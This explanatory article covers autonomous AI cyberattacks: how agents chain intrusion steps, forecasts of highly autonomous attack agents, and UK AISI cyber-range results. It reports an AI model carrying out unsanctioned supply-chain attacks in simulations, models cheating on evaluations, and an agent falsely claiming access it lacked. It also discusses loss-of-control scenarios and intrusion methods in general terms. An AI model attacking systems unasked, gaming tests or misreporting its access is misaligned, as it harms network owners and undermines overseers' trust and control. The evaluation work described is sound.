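# Cyberattacks by autonomous AI agents and the infrastructure they could reach

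## What is an autonomous cyberattack?

An autonomous cyberattack is an intrusion into computer systems in which an AI agent, rather than a person, works out each step and carries it out. A person may still choose the target, pay for the computing power and collect the proceeds. The agent reads what the network sends back, guesses at a weakness, tests the guess and tries something else if it is wrong. For decades only trained people could do this work, so their number limited how many serious attacks a criminal group or a government could run at once.

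### Agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it can describe an intrusion but can't act on a network. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and it chooses each action based on the result of the last. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, breaks the loop into steps. The model writes a plan and selects a tool, the tool runs and returns a result, and the model evaluates that result before choosing again. An agent can take dozens of actions this way without human input. Many agents also keep notes in some form of memory, which matters in an intrusion because a password found in the first hour may only become useful in the tenth.

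The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and standing instructions. With the right scaffold, a general-purpose model and ordinary security tools can do much of an advanced intrusion team's work, according to *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, the security firm Irregular's analysis of a 2025 espionage campaign. Scaffolds also affect test results. For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used a simple scaffold and capped each task at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI says that its results therefore understate what the models can do. So a finding that a model "cannot" do something usually means that it could not do it with one scaffold and one token limit.

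### How an attack unfolds

Suppose an attacker wants the customer records of a regional water company. The sequence of steps toward that goal is called the attack chain. It starts with reconnaissance, which means finding out which of the company's machines face the internet, what software they run, and who works there. The attacker then needs initial access, the first foothold inside the network. An employee who types a password into a fake login page may be enough to provide it.

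That foothold is often a machine with little of value on it. The attacker therefore moves to other machines in the same network, which is called lateral movement, and looks for higher privileges, such as an administrator's rights instead of a clerk's. These two stages tend to repeat, since each new machine may provide access to the next. The last stage is the effect, which can be copying the records, locking them up for ransom, or switching something off. Lists of stages vary. Highland Council's *What you can do to combat cyber attacks* describes the same process in four stages (survey, delivery, breach and affect).

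At each stage, an attacker gets through by using a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a system or in the way people use it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sorts vulnerabilities into flaws, features and user error. A flaw is a mistake in the software. A feature works as its designers intended, but an attacker finds a way to misuse it. User error includes leaving a default password unchanged. An exploit is a method or program that uses a software flaw to do something the system should forbid. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no fix exists yet. A credential is anything that proves identity to a computer, such as a password or a digital key. An attacker with a working credential may not need an exploit, because the login looks legitimate.

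The water company's office computers, which handle email and billing, are information technology (IT). The machines that monitor and control the pumps and valves are operational technology (OT), and the controllers, sensors and operator stations that run the plant together form an industrial control system (ICS). An attacker can steal customer records through IT alone but has to reach OT to stop the water, often by way of the office network. This makes tests of AI agents harder to interpret. When AISI tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on one of its simulated networks, the model got stuck in the IT sections, so the test showed little about how it would handle industrial controls if it reached them.

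### Degrees of autonomy

The theft of the water company's records can go ahead with very different amounts of human work.

At the low end of autonomy, the model only advises. The attacker pastes the results of a scan into a chat window, asks what looks weak and types every command himself. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) puts this at level 2 on a scale from 0 (no tools) to 5 (full autonomy). Its example is PentestGPT, an assistant for penetration testers, the professionals who break into systems with the owner's permission.

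Next, the model executes steps under direction. The attacker tells an agent to examine the company's login page, and the agent runs the tools, reports back and waits for the next order. How much work this saves depends on how closely the attacker supervises. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) distinguishes between a person who approves each action ("in the loop") and a person who sets limits in advance and watches the agent work within them ("on the loop"). It traces most disputes about "human oversight" to confusion between the two. An attacker can run many agents if he only sets limits, but only a handful if he must approve every command. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 had already moved well toward lighter supervision, with the AI carrying out an estimated 80–90% of the operation, as Csernatoni and Pawlak recount.

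An agent given only a goal needs even less human direction. The attacker writes "get the customer records", and the agent does its own reconnaissance, abandons routes that lead nowhere and decides when the job is finished. In early 2026 it was still doubtful that agents could do this. The International AI Safety Report, published that February, found that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences", in a passage quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*. By December AISI had results from Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks) built with no deliberate way through. Two OpenAI models, given only an objective, broke in on every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

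An agent can also carry out a cyberattack that nobody asked for. For example, a consultant might ask an agent to estimate household demand for water, and the agent might find that the best data are inside the water company's network and break in to get them. Agents have behaved similarly in tests. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target by compromising software or a supplier that the target trusts.) A month earlier, AISI had described unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during an exercise that compared seven models on two cyber ranges.

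Published scales of AI autonomy mostly rank how much a person does. One that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces runs from AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Whether anyone wanted the attack is a separate question, so it seems wrong to rank an attack nobody asked for one level above an attack by an agent with a goal. An agent under fairly close supervision can still take a step that nobody ordered, and one that works alone for a week may act only on the targets its operator named. For any incident involving an agent, it helps to ask separately how much of the work a person did and whether a person chose the target.

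### Tool or attacker

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a March 2026 report by Kraprayoon, Ee, Rosen and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers agents both as a new tool for attackers and as a new threat actor, the security industry's term for whoever is behind an attack.

As a tool, an agent mainly saves skilled labour. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article by members of the same team, cites an analysis of Russian operations in Ukraine by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment. The Russian attacks became much cruder within weeks of the invasion because the operators ran out of prepared technical resources and fell back on whatever opportunities they could find. Agents would ease that shortage. But the tool still has a human user, who has a motive that investigators can look for and something to lose, and who can usually call the operation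 off.

An agent becomes an attacker in its own right when it pursues an attack that its operators did not intend. If they also cannot reliably stop it, that is loss of control. Kraprayoon, Ee and colleagues describe three scenarios in which this could happen. The agent may drift from its goal, as when a system built to disrupt a foreign military network spreads into civilian networks and shuts down hospitals. An adversary may take over the channel that the operators use to command the agent and turn the agent against them. Or several agents, each working as designed, may interact in a way that none of their operators foresaw and cause outages across friendly systems. Kraprayoon, Ee and colleagues consider the risk of a self-sustaining rogue agent more speculative than that of deliberate use. GPT-6 Astra's attacks fall well short of a self-sustaining rogue agent because, although nobody had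 sanctioned them, they took place inside a simulation that AISI ran.

Software escaped its makers' control long before AI agents existed. On 2 November 1988, system administrators across the United States found their machines infected with the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. Within 24 hours it had reached thousands of machines at universities, military sites and medical research facilities, about a tenth of all those then on the internet. No one was steering it, but its code was fixed and it used the same methods everywhere. Once defenders recognise and block the methods of such a program, it has no others to use. An AI agent that is blocked can read the error message, look for another way in and write itself a new tool. In Zero Energy, as Help Net Security reports, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired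 their own tools.

### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

Kraprayoon, Ee and colleagues coined the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" (HACCA) for an AI system that can run multi-stage cyber campaigns by itself at the level of today's top criminal hacking groups or state-affiliated attackers. They set the minimum capability using a scale from the research organisation RAND that sorts cyber operations by resources. The scale runs from an amateur with up to $1,000 and several days to a top-priority operation by a leading state, with up to 1,000 people and $1 billion. A HACCA must match at least the middle category, in which ten experienced hackers spend several months and up to $1 million on one operation. That is roughly the size of a ransomware syndicate such as Conti or REvil.

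The definition requires two sets of capabilities. The offensive set is the ability to carry out multi-stage attacks on well-defended networks over weeks to years while staying hidden and keeping access. The operational set is everything needed to keep the campaign running, such as finding and paying for computers, coordinating many copies of the agent and avoiding shutdown. An agent with only the offensive set still depends on somebody to rent the servers. Csernatoni and Pawlak treat the operational set as the boundary between a useful tool and a "potentially persistent cyber actor".

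The HACCA team extended two trends to estimate when such a system might be feasible. Both are trends in the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for it. METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons for software engineering, which the team used as a stand-in for the operational capabilities. AISI measures them for hacking tasks. The team set the target time horizon at one working month, or about 192 hours. Human intruders need only about 48 minutes to get from the first machine to a second and about three days to take data out, but whole campaigns last months or years.

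| | Software engineering (METR) | Hacking tasks (AISI) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting time horizon | 6 hours 34 minutes (December 2025) | 1 hour 20 minutes (about mid-2025) |
| Doubling time | about 7 months | about 8 months |
| Doublings needed | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Projected date | late 2028 | second quarter of 2030 |

This reasoning gives the forecast of 2028–2030, which is presented as a naive sketch. If a HACCA needed a time horizon of six months, the window would move to 2030–2032. A 50% success rate may also be too low a bar, since some steps in an intrusion allow only one attempt before the defenders notice. At 80% reliability, the time horizon in the table falls from 6 hours 34 minutes to 55 minutes. But an attacker who can easily retry, as in the search for new exploits, needs only a low success rate.

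The forecast came before the results of late 2026, and its doubling times now look too long. In February 2026, AISI revised its own estimate to 4.7 months, and two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded that trend. AISI also interprets METR's data as showing a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. Redoing the forecast's calculation with these rates moves the software date to about September 2027 and the hacking date to spring 2028. This substitution is rough, because the newer rates are for 80% reliability and AISI says its fitted curve is not a prediction. AISI also underestimated the pace of progress. It had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

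None of this makes GPT-6.2 Astra a HACCA. In Zero Energy, the models worked with their safeguards off and from a better starting position than the testers had intended. They faced automated protection but no human defenders. The faster model's median run took 15.4 hours, while the definition specifies weeks or months. The range also tested only the offensive set of capabilities. No model had to find its own servers, pay for them or survive an attempt to switch it off, and a HACCA becomes feasible only when all the necessary capabilities are good enough.

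## How does an AI agent break into a network?

An AI agent breaks into a network by repeating a loop. It observes the target, guesses at a weakness, tests the guess, reads the result, records what it learned and chooses what to try next. Much of this is not new, since attackers have used automated tools for decades. A language model helps a lot at some stages and very little at others.

### The loop

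Suppose an agent is told only to get the regional water company's customer records. A scan returns the company's website, a login page for staff who work from home, and an old portal where contractors once uploaded invoices. A fixed script can make that list just as well and for less money, but the agent can also read related text for clues. A help page might name the firm that built the portal, and a job advert might mention the software that the billing team uses. A script can only use such clues if somebody wrote a rule for each one beforehand.

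The agent then needs a hypothesis. The portal looks about ten years old, so it may still have its original administrator password, or it may show one contractor's invoices to another. A vulnerability scanner, a script that checks for a long list of known flaws, can test the first idea. The second flaw may exist only in this company's portal, so it wouldn't be on any list. Help Net Security reports that the models in AISI's Zero Energy range drew on cryptography, operating-system internals and network protocol analysis for their hypotheses. None of AISI's earlier ranges had produced this kind of problem-solving.

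AI agents usually break in using ordinary techniques. According to Irregular, the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign relied on familiar open-source testing tools and put their effort into the software that connected those tools to the model. Unlike a script running the same tools, an agent can rewrite one that doesn't fit the target.

If the original password fails, the portal's reply might mean that the password is wrong, that the account is locked, or that the portal only accepts logins from inside the company. A script that checks only for success treats all three replies the same, while an agent can respond differently to each. But models make mistakes at this stage. The agent in the espionage campaign regularly claimed access it did not have, and people had to check whether the stolen credentials worked, which slowed the campaign.

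AISI ran into a similar problem when it had several models look for flaws in a copy of its own cloud platform, as described in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. Reviews of the source code produced the most reports of "high" and "critical" flaws, but an experienced engineer found that many were less serious than the models claimed or impossible to exploit in practice. Agents that probed the running system gave more conclusive results, probably in part because such an agent can check its own claim by trying to reach the data.

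A long intrusion produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold has to keep the important parts. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* tested models with a compaction tool, which let them keep track of more of their history in the same space. A script can also save results, but only the kinds its author specified, whereas an agent can note that the old portal names a member of the billing team before it is clear whether the name will matter.

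The agent now chooses to leave the portal and try the staff login, using that person's name and a password from an old leak. The login works and gives the agent a clerk's access to the network. The loop starts again, and the agent observes the company's internal machines. In AISI's cloud exercise, one model started with an ordinary researcher's access and found a way to other users' data that required five separate steps. A script that checks for flaws one at a time can't detect that five of them can be combined in this way. The model used less than £150 worth of tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the path afterwards, but they thought a routine review would have been unlikely to find it.

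### Four routes in

The clerk's leaked password is only one kind of initial access. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways, according to the NCSC figures in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Attackers exploited public-facing applications, exploited remote services, misused valid accounts, or used phishing (fake messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files). The first two target services exposed to the internet. The figures have no separate category for trusted suppliers, but an attacker who logs in with a contractor's account would probably count as misusing a valid account.

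Organisations expose services to the internet because customers, staff and contractors need to reach them from outside. Many also have services online that they have forgotten about, and critical sectors such as energy run old systems that were never designed to be connected to the internet. Agents make it easier to find these services and, above all, to test unusual ones. A company's own booking system, for example, has no published list of flaws, so in the past a person had to study it. The weaknesses are often ordinary. NCSC guidance from November 2026 pointed to default or leaked credentials, configuration mistakes, and weak interfaces between programs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

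Attackers can use stolen credentials to enter a network because people reuse passwords and organisations forget to close former employees' accounts. Thieves have already collected huge numbers of passwords, so an agent doesn't have to steal any. Instead, it can do the tedious work for the attacker, such as sorting through a leak, matching names to employers and working out what each account can open. Organisations can fairly easily make this route harder to use by requiring a physical key or a code from the employee's phone as well as a password.

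Suppliers are harder to shut out, because an organisation has to trust them to use what they sell. The water company runs billing software written by another firm, installs its updates, and may let a maintenance firm log in to fix faults. An attacker who compromises the billing software's maker could reach every customer that installs the next update. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, has said that "far too many of our organisations and supply chains" rest on weak technology, as Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* reports. Agents can reduce the work of finding out who supplies whom and of searching suppliers' code for flaws. The models in AISI's cloud exercise found supply-chain weaknesses as well as the five-step path. But the attacker has to break into the supplier first, so this route still takes a lot of effort for anyone after a single small victim.

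The last route is to deceive people whose jobs require them to deal with strangers. A help desk resets passwords for callers it can't see, and an accounts clerk opens invoices from firms she has never heard of. A careful deception used to take hours of research for each person. An agent can read the clerk's public profile, write a message that fits her job, and answer her questions if she replies. This kind of deception is called social engineering, and *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the attacks that agents speed up. Simulated networks provide little evidence about it, however. Zero Energy had no real users, so its results can't show how well a model would trick an employee.

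### What speed, scale and low cost change

The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency noted that none of the weaknesses were new and the agents' tools gave attackers nothing they could not already get. Attackers had gained speed, scale and persistence at a lower cost, partly through ready-made attack scaffolds such as ARTEX.

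The low cost of running an agent can make smaller victims worth attacking. Suppose a criminal thinks he has a 1% chance of extorting $5,000 from a small charity, so the attempt is worth $50 to him on average. That won't pay for a day of a skilled hacker's time, but it is more than enough to run an agent. In the tests where AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, the average run cost around $10. A real attacker would also have to pay for servers and go to the trouble of collecting the money, which makes the charity a slightly less attractive target.

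The attacker can also run many copies at once. If a thousand agents each try a different organisation and each has a 1% chance of getting in, about ten will succeed. That is enough for a criminal who doesn't care which organisations they are. A spy agency that wants one particular ministry gains much less, since the copies all examine the same few entrances, tend to overlook the same things, and create a lot of activity that defenders may notice. Copies can still divide up the work on a single target. Lazer and colleagues describe a common design in which a coordinating agent assigns tasks to specialised agents that share a memory, so they can all use a password that one of them finds.

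It is easy to overestimate how fast agents work. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, for example, took 42.6 hours. Agents save time over human teams because they read each result as soon as it arrives and work through nights and weekends. This gives defenders less time to deal with a newly discovered flaw before an attacker uses it. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, has advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities in their connected systems within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

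AI agents may increase the risk most for neglected systems. A forgotten, insecure server at a small council was often safe because no competent attacker took the time to look at it. An agent can check the thousandth server as carefully as the first. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* quotes Horne as saying that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities at a scale that was "once unimaginable". The NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably be using AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

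An agent still needs some path to the target. If the only way into the water company is a login that requires a physical key, running a million copies of the agent doesn't help unless one of them can get the key or trick somebody who has it. This is why some operators keep their most important systems behind an air gap, with no network connection to the outside. The Zero Energy models did not have to solve the access problem in full, because a setup error let them reach internal systems from the start. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker would still have to "obtain initial access, and avoid or outpace any detection".

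AI agents' ability to avoid detection seems to be improving more slowly than their ability to find flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Its evasion score was 52%, compared with 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. One firm's comparison of two models is weak evidence of a general pattern.

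Defenders can also make each turn of the loop less useful to the attacker. The NCSC's guidance recommends error messages that reveal nothing to outsiders, which give an agent less information, and limits on how many requests an account can make, which slow the agent down. It also suggests placing tripwires, such as fake credentials, where no legitimate user would go. An agent that picks one up reveals its presence and wastes part of its budget on a dead end.

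### The arithmetic of long chains

Even when a path exists, the agent has to complete every step of it. The Last Ones, an AISI range that simulates an attack on a company network, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A later version of the model finished it in 6 of 10.

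If each of the 32 steps has the same independent chance of success, p, the chance of completing all of them is p³². A completion rate of 30% implies that p is about 96.3%, and a rate of 60% implies about 98.4%. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of completed attacks. In a longer chain, the same gain per step would multiply that number by more than two.

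| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 32 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 35% | 3% | below 0.01% |
| 96.3% | 69% | 30% | 2% |
| 98.4% | 85% | 60% | 20% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 85% | 61% |

An agent can also improve its chances by trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, three attempts all fail about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so at least one succeeds about 66% of the time.

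Real steps, though, are not independent or equally hard. An agent that fails at a step can often try again or find a way around it. If it had a 90% chance of success at each step and no retries, it would complete 32 steps about 3% of the time. If it could retry each failed step once with the same chance of success, its success rate per step would rise to 99% and its completion rate to about 72%. This probably explains much of why agents that recover well from mistakes do so much better on long chains.

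A single hard step can also account for most of the failures. If 31 of the steps almost never fail and one works 31% of the time, the completion rate is again about 30%, but improving the 31 easy steps makes almost no difference. The completion rate alone isn't enough to tell this case from the one with 32 equally reliable steps.

The same caution applies to separate attempts. When an agent fails because it lacks a skill or can't find any way into the network, the next attempt will probably fail for the same reason, so three attempts are little more likely to succeed than one. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, failed every time on Zero Energy.

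Failed attempts can make later ones harder too, because defenders may notice them. If each of the 32 steps carried a 2% chance that defenders would spot and remove the agent, nearly half of the otherwise successful attacks would end early. Retries add to this risk because each extra action could be noticed. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so its completion rates don't account for detection. The risk of detection depends on the defenders' equipment. During AISI's cloud exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged repeated attempts to assume credentials.

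### What a larger budget buys

AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes two ways an attacker can use more computation. The attacker can let one attempt run longer, which gives the agent time to explore and fix its mistakes, or run several shorter attempts and hope that one succeeds. For a long chain of attack steps, short attempts alone are not enough. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a hundred attempts of one million tokens each would probably all have failed.

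The number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. According to AISI, a task that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. This pattern is based only on cyber and software tasks, and individual tasks vary a lot around it.

Larger token budgets also bring diminishing returns on a given set of tasks. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds five points, going from 30% to 50% takes four doublings, or 16 times as many tokens. Until late 2025, many models couldn't make use of that many tokens because they lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from errors. Newer models gain more from a large budget, and the gains seem to be largest where an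 agent can check its own work, as it can in hacking by testing whether an exploit works.

Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. An attack that costs $60 per attempt and works 30% of the time costs $200 per success. Cost per success is high when the budget for each attempt is very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again because more of the extra tokens go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal error or is following a route that leads nowhere. Once it starts rising, an attacker would do better to start a new attempt or, if any target will do, to pick another one.

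## How far do agents get in controlled tests?

In April 2026, the best model AISI had tested finished The Last Ones in three runs out of ten. By December, two models had taken over the harder Zero Energy network in every run they completed, though they had a head start and nobody was defending the network.

### Hacking challenges

AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, first with questions in a chat window and later with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to reach a hidden piece of text. Success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from DSIT, the government department that AISI belongs to. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task, which can require ten years of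 experience. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

These challenges are easier than a real intrusion because they test one skill at a time and the model starts with the information that there is a weakness to find. An intruder on the water company's network has to combine many skills, without knowing which machine is weak or whether any of them is.

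Scores can also mislead if models cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For example, if a challenge's designers leave the flag in a log file by mistake, a model can get full marks by reading the log, without exploiting anything. The score is then a poor measure of the intended skill, but the same behavior could help in a real attack, since a real administrator can also leave a password in a log file. Capability scores also don't measure whether an agent keeps to its assignment, which GPT-6 Astra did not always do in AISI's simulations.

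### Cyber time horizons

AISI measures time horizons for hacking with its narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained tasks. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It runs a model on every task and works out how the success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it still succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the 50% in the HACCA forecast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, had a time horizon of 16 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens.

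AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, which raised the implied yearly growth from about 2.8 times to about 5.9 times. The newer estimate is based on only a few models, but it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them was left out.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then exceeded even the faster trend, and a rough calculation gives an idea of the jump. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours takes about 4.9 doublings, or almost two years at the faster rate. About eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. (If Sonnet 4.5 was below the trend when it came out, the jump was somewhat smaller.)

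AISI could not tell from these results how long the time horizon had become. Estimating it requires tasks that a model sometimes fails, because they show where its reliability starts to drop. Mythos Preview failed none of the six longest tasks. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time within the token limit, and the sixth every time without the limit. Since the longest task takes an expert 12 hours, AISI can't use the suite to distinguish a time horizon of 20 hours from one of 200. AISI can still calculate time horizons for other models, but only with the token limit, because their success rates are too high without it.

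Six tasks is also a very small sample, and AISI has timed few people on them. A different six might have included one that defeated both models. In May 2026, AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an exception or part of a faster trend. AISI raised its forecasts several times in 2026, and by December it saw no evidence that the acceleration was slowing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

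The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly comes from general improvements in autonomy and programming. If so, developers can't prevent a model from becoming a capable attacker just by leaving hacking out of its training.

### Ranges with a planted route

In an earlier experiment, described by Anthropic, researchers tested six language models on ten simulated networks. One network was based on the Equifax breach, in which hackers stole the data of a large credit agency, and another on the attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel-pipeline operator. The researchers gave the models Incalmo, a toolkit for network attacks, and told them little beyond the scenario and the goal. With Incalmo, all six models at least partly succeeded on the Equifax network, and five did on the Colonial Pipeline network. Results on the other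 networks were mixed. None of the networks had active defences.

AISI built an attack route into The Last Ones, its 32-step simulation of a company network, and the agent starts with access to that network. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks. No model had completed The Last Ones at that point. Mythos Preview did so two months later, in 3 of 10 runs. That success rate was too low to count as reliable, so the report's judgement still held for a little while after the first completion.

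Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across its ten runs. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Three of Mythos Preview's runs completed every step, so the other seven averaged about 18. An unfinished run could still do harm in a real network, for example if the agent reached a machine holding customer records at step 15.

In May, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, while GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. Ten runs each are too few to conclude that the newer checkpoint was twice as good. If two equally able models had nine successes between them in ten runs each, their totals would differ by three or more over a third of the time by chance alone.

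The results on Cooling Tower, a seven-step simulation of an attack on an industrial control system, are better evidence of improvement. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's office-network sections and never finished, but the newer checkpoint finished in 3 of 10 runs, becoming the first model to complete the range. Models first completed Cooling Tower later than The Last Ones, even though it has far fewer steps, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. Completing the simulation is also weak evidence of what an agent could do at a real plant, where it would have to deal with physical equipment and safety systems.

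AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. AISI also expected that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, a US security firm, helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range tests whether a model can find and exploit a route through a network whose designers did not plant one.

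The Zero Energy results are more informative because the designers tried to leave no route to the goal, whereas they had built one into The Last Ones. The NCSC's review also found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, a Spanish-language article that takes this detail from another outlet's summary. If every model had failed, though, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no way through.

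The simulated company divides its network into three parts, for office work, systems management and research. Each has its own Active directory forest, a Microsoft system for controlling accounts and permissions, so an account in the office part doesn't automatically give access to the research part. Administrators use their most powerful accounts only from a dedicated workstation, which makes it harder to steal their passwords through an ordinary office computer. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic to prevent tampering and eavesdropping. Endpoint protection software automatically watches individual machines for malicious activity.

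Each model started on a machine with standard security-testing tools and a connection to the network, but no network login. Its goal was to take administrative control of the research part of the network. To prove it had done so, it had to recover the scrambled version of the chief administrator's password that the system stores.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
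| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, but as Thesis9 points out, building a test is a different task from passing it. A fair comparison would measure how long human experts take to attack the same network.

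Going by the medians, both models cost roughly $10 or $11 per hour to run, and GPT-6.2 Astra cost less per run because it finished sooner. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, within the 100 million that AISI allowed per run on The Last Ones, so a bigger token budget can't be the main reason it did so much better than the models AISI had tested in April.

Twelve successes in a row are also much stronger evidence of reliability than 3 or 6 out of 10. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this range is probably higher than that. This applies only to the same network under the same conditions, and even a hundred more runs on Zero Energy would be weak evidence of how the model would perform against a company with a different network design.

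The Astra models did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, possibly because the range has a few very hard obstacles that Sol could never pass and the Astra models could pass nearly every time. That would fit AISI's observation that both Astra models did "original and experimental security research" instead of only applying known techniques. But AISI acknowledges that Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

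### What helped and hindered the models

The router error matters most for interpreting the result. AISI meant the models to start by breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, but a misconfigured router, which AISI's review missed, let them skip that stage and reach protected internal services directly. They still had no credentials and had to complete every other stage. The runs are therefore good evidence of how well models can turn a foothold into full control, but weak evidence of whether they can break in from outside.

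The router error was in the equipment that AISI used to run the test, and AISI can't say from these runs how often the models would have succeeded without it. Real companies misconfigure routers too, though, and a capable attacker would take advantage. The next version will correct the error and test an outside start and an inside start separately.

AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections because they did not work well inside the simulation. The set includes Credential Guard, which keeps login secrets apart from the rest of the operating system. Intruders often move between machines by stealing such secrets, so turning these protections off may have made the range easier, though it is unclear by how much. The machines also lacked software fixes from September 2026 onward. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI, so the network was at least ten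 weeks behind. Many real organisations are just as slow to install fixes, but a well-run one would be faster.

Zero Energy had no human or AI team to respond to an attack. Even the fastest run lasted more than five hours, and a median GPT-6.2 Astra run started in the early evening would have lasted until the next morning. In a closely watched network, that would give defenders plenty of time to notice an intruder and disconnect the affected machines. Peter Haigh of the NCSC has said that such attacks would be detectable, but that detection only helps if defenders react in time. The runs also ended as soon as the model recovered the administrator's password data, so they did not test whether it could keep its access or do damage.

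AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make OpenAI's models refuse or limit help with hacking. Its results therefore measure what the models can do, which may differ greatly from what a customer can get them to do. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for higher-risk requests, and it reserves a more permissive version for approved security professionals, whose use it monitors. A criminal with an ordinary account would have to get around these restrictions to use the capabilities measured in the Zero Energy results.

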